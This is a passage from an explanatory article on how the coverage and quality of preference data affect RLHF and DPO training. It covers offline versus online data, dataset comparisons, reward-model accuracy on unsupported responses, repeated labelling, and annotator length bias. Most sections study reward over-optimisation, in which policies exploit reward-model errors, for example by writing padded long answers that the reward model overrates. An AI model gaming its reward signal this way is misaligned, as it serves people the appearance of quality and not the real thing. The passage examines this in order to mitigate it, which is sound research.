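On the chatbot comparisons, however, the shuffled data came much closer to online performance. It also matched online training when the researchers replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three tasks. Coverage may therefore matter more for larger models or other losses.

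High-quality responses didn't close the gap either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of preferred responses matters most, but two samples from the same policy may differ too little to provide much training signal, and both were far from what the starting model wrote. Pairs with one response from the starting model worked better than pairs of responses from two later policies.

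Online training used no new gold labels, because the preference model that judged the fresh responses was trained only on the original dataset. Its advantage came from applying the same information to the policy's current responses. This is a reason to train a separate reward model on broad data instead of training the policy directly on the comparisons. But the preference model became less accurate as the policy drifted, and the online policies eventually over-optimised too. All these IPO runs also penalised departures from a reference policy, so they don't show what would happen without that penalty.

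### Comparing whole datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran DPO on five public datasets with the same training settings. The table shows average scores across 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
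| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

TuluDPO, a general-purpose mixture, had the highest average for both models. The coding dataset, which is narrower, raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen improved by a similar amount on HumanEval and its science score did not fall, so the harm also depended on the model.

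The datasets differ in size, label quality and sources, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Djuhera and colleagues also combined all five into a mixture called UltraMix, removing noisy and redundant comparisons. It was 30% smaller than TuluDPO but did better on key benchmarks. Removing bad data may have mattered as much as combining sources. Curation also seemed to matter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), where adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed dataset brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved performance steadily.

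### Coverage and the shape of the loss

The same data can produce very different policies under different losses. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a bound that includes both coverage and the loss. Let π* be the ideal policy for the chosen loss. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, it is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Let Δ be the error in a trained policy's log-probabilities, after subtracting its average for each prompt. Their coverage condition is

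(mean of Δ² on responses from π*) ≤ C · (mean of Δ² on responses in the data)

This is a single-policy condition, and shared features can satisfy it even when some responses are missing from the data. If training brings the loss within ε of its minimum, the KL divergence of the trained policy from π* is roughly proportional to √(Cε/c) for small ε, where c is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises as the policy moves away from the best fit.

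The result depends on Agarwal and colleagues' assumption that every log-probability lies within R/4 of zero, for some limit R. Every response then has a probability of at least e^(−R/4), so with 10⁹⁰ possible responses, R must exceed 800. DPO's curvature shrinks exponentially as R grows, which makes c tiny. The result therefore seems compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that DPO needs all-policy coverage, because the tiny c reflects the difficulty of covering so many responses.

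In their summarisation study, they kept the data fixed and varied the loss and the reference policy. A 770-million-parameter T5 model trained with DPO improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the version trained with IPO's squared loss stayed stable. Near the end of training, they estimated c at 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. With equal C and ε, those values would make the bound about 55 times as large for DPO as for IPO. Removing the reference policy from the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse. The experiment shows that a stable loss can prevent a collapse without broader data, but it doesn't test the effect of coverage.

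### Accuracy inside and outside the data

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset is much less accurate on responses unlike those in it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained the reward model to predict the next token of responses in its own training data as well as to score them. They call a response supported if the predicted probability of every token in it is above zero, and unsupported otherwise. (A softmax never gives exactly zero, so any practical version needs a cut-off.)

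The researchers collected responses throughout reinforcement learning and compared each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of supported pairs but only 58.10% of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because by then the policy had also learned to favour responses that the reward model overrated.

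Dai and colleagues then trained policies with a method that gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the estimated value of supported ones unchanged. It achieved the highest gold reward with all three sizes of reward model, while the comparison methods, including PPO with no KL penalty, mostly over-optimised. It also avoided over-optimisation at KL divergences where KL-penalised policies had already begun to get worse. This suggests that a policy can safely move far from its starting point while it stays within the region the data covers. Broader data would therefore give it more room, but the method would still have to keep it from leaving that region.

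Support in the data didn't guarantee accurate scores. The reward model was wrong on about a quarter of supported pairs, roughly the same error rate as on its ordinary test set.

### Labels that follow the policy

Fresh labels cover what the policy currently produces, so the developer doesn't have to predict its output in advance. In the forum-post example, 20,000 samples from the reference policy would include about 200 copies of C, the worthless padded summary, while 20,000 from the optimal policy at β = 1 would include about 2,160. Using the new samples as data would lower the highest possible coverage coefficient for any policy from 100 to about 9. The developer wouldn't need to know that C was a problem, because the reward model's mistake would make C common in the new sample.

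This works only while the policy's output stays varied. If an unpenalised policy produced only C, every fresh pair would contain two copies of C, and the labels would provide no information. The developer would have to compare C with summaries from earlier policies.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of labelling with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. The policies were almost unpenalised for KL divergence, because with β = 0.0001 the penalty was only 0.02 points of reward at 200 nats.

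After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergences, provided each new policy started from the original model. This held even when the reward model was trained on only the latest round's comparisons, the same number as in the first round. Fresh responses therefore helped without a larger training set, although the developer still had to pay for all four rounds of labels.

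Combining the comparisons from every round worked best, but it made the reward model's training set four times as large. A sample drawn from all four rounds, but only as large as one, did slightly better than the latest round alone. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every method tested. Starting each round from the previous policy worked badly, because policies that had over-optimised rarely recovered, even when better labels improved the reward model.

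In this experiment, the gold model supplied the labels and also measured quality, so the labels were correct by definition. The experiment can't show whether repeated labelling would correct a mistake that human annotators share.

### When covered responses still get the wrong score

More labels can average out random disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use memories of them, participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when their original preference was strong (73.9%) than when it was slight (58.6%).

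Ignoring ties, you'd expect 68% agreement if a person picked their favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If five people favoured the same response and each picked it 80% of the time, the majority would pick it 94% of the time. But if all five favoured the worse response, adding votes would make the wrong label more likely.

A bias that annotators share is harder to measure than inconsistency, because measuring it requires a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the same kind of judgement. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of their five datasets. The disagreements could come from random error, shared bias or the reward model's own mistakes. Labels may be wrong even where the reward model agrees with them, since it and the annotators might both favour long answers.

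A reward model can also learn to favour length from annotators who have no bias towards it, if the better answers in the data are usually longer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes length as one of several spurious features that reward models can learn to rely on. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, favoured length more than people did.

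This invented example separates a misleading pattern in the data from a bias in the labels. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 points to the reader, and every 100 words subtracts 0.2 points. Answers are 100 to 1,000 words long. The reward model has unlimited labels and learns one weight for correctness and one for length, both starting at zero.

| Data and labels | Weight on correctness | Weight per 100 words | Top-scoring answer | True reward |
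|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer always 100 words longer, unbiased labels | 0.9 | 0.9 | Correct, 1,000 words | 0 |
| Correct answer sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, unbiased labels | 2 | −0.2 | Correct, 100 words | 1.8 |
| Same broad data, biased labels | 2 | 0.3 | Correct, 1,000 words | 0 |

In the first row, correctness and length always change together. The labels determine only the sum of the two weights, 1.8, and training splits it equally. Adding comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter lets the labels determine each weight separately, which fixes the problem.

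In the last row, annotators add 0.3 points for every 100 words instead of subtracting 0.2. The data has the same coverage as in the second row, and the reward model predicts the annotators' choices as well as any model could. An unpenalised policy then writes 1,000-word answers. More responses of any kind, or fresh labels from the same annotators, would leave the weights unchanged.

Miao and colleagues propose a reward model that keeps information useful for predicting preferences and discards the rest. This can remove incidental details, but if length helps predict the labels throughout the data, the training objective favors keeping it.

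A reward model can also be too simple for the preferences it has to learn. Suppose people want longer answers on 70% of prompts and shorter ones on the other 30%, and each 100 words of difference changes the true reward by 1 point in either case. A model with a single weight for length can't represent both preferences. Across all prompts, the longer answer wins 59% of the time, so the weight settles at about +0.37 per 100 words. The policy then writes long answers to every prompt, and more data from the same mixture only makes the estimate more precise.

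If the developer broadened the data so that 70% of the prompts called for short answers, the weight would become −0.37 and the errors would move to the other prompts. With fresh labels from the policy's own prompts, the weight would still be a compromise, but it would at least fit the mix of prompts the policy receives. To get both kinds of prompt right, the reward model would have to distinguish between them.
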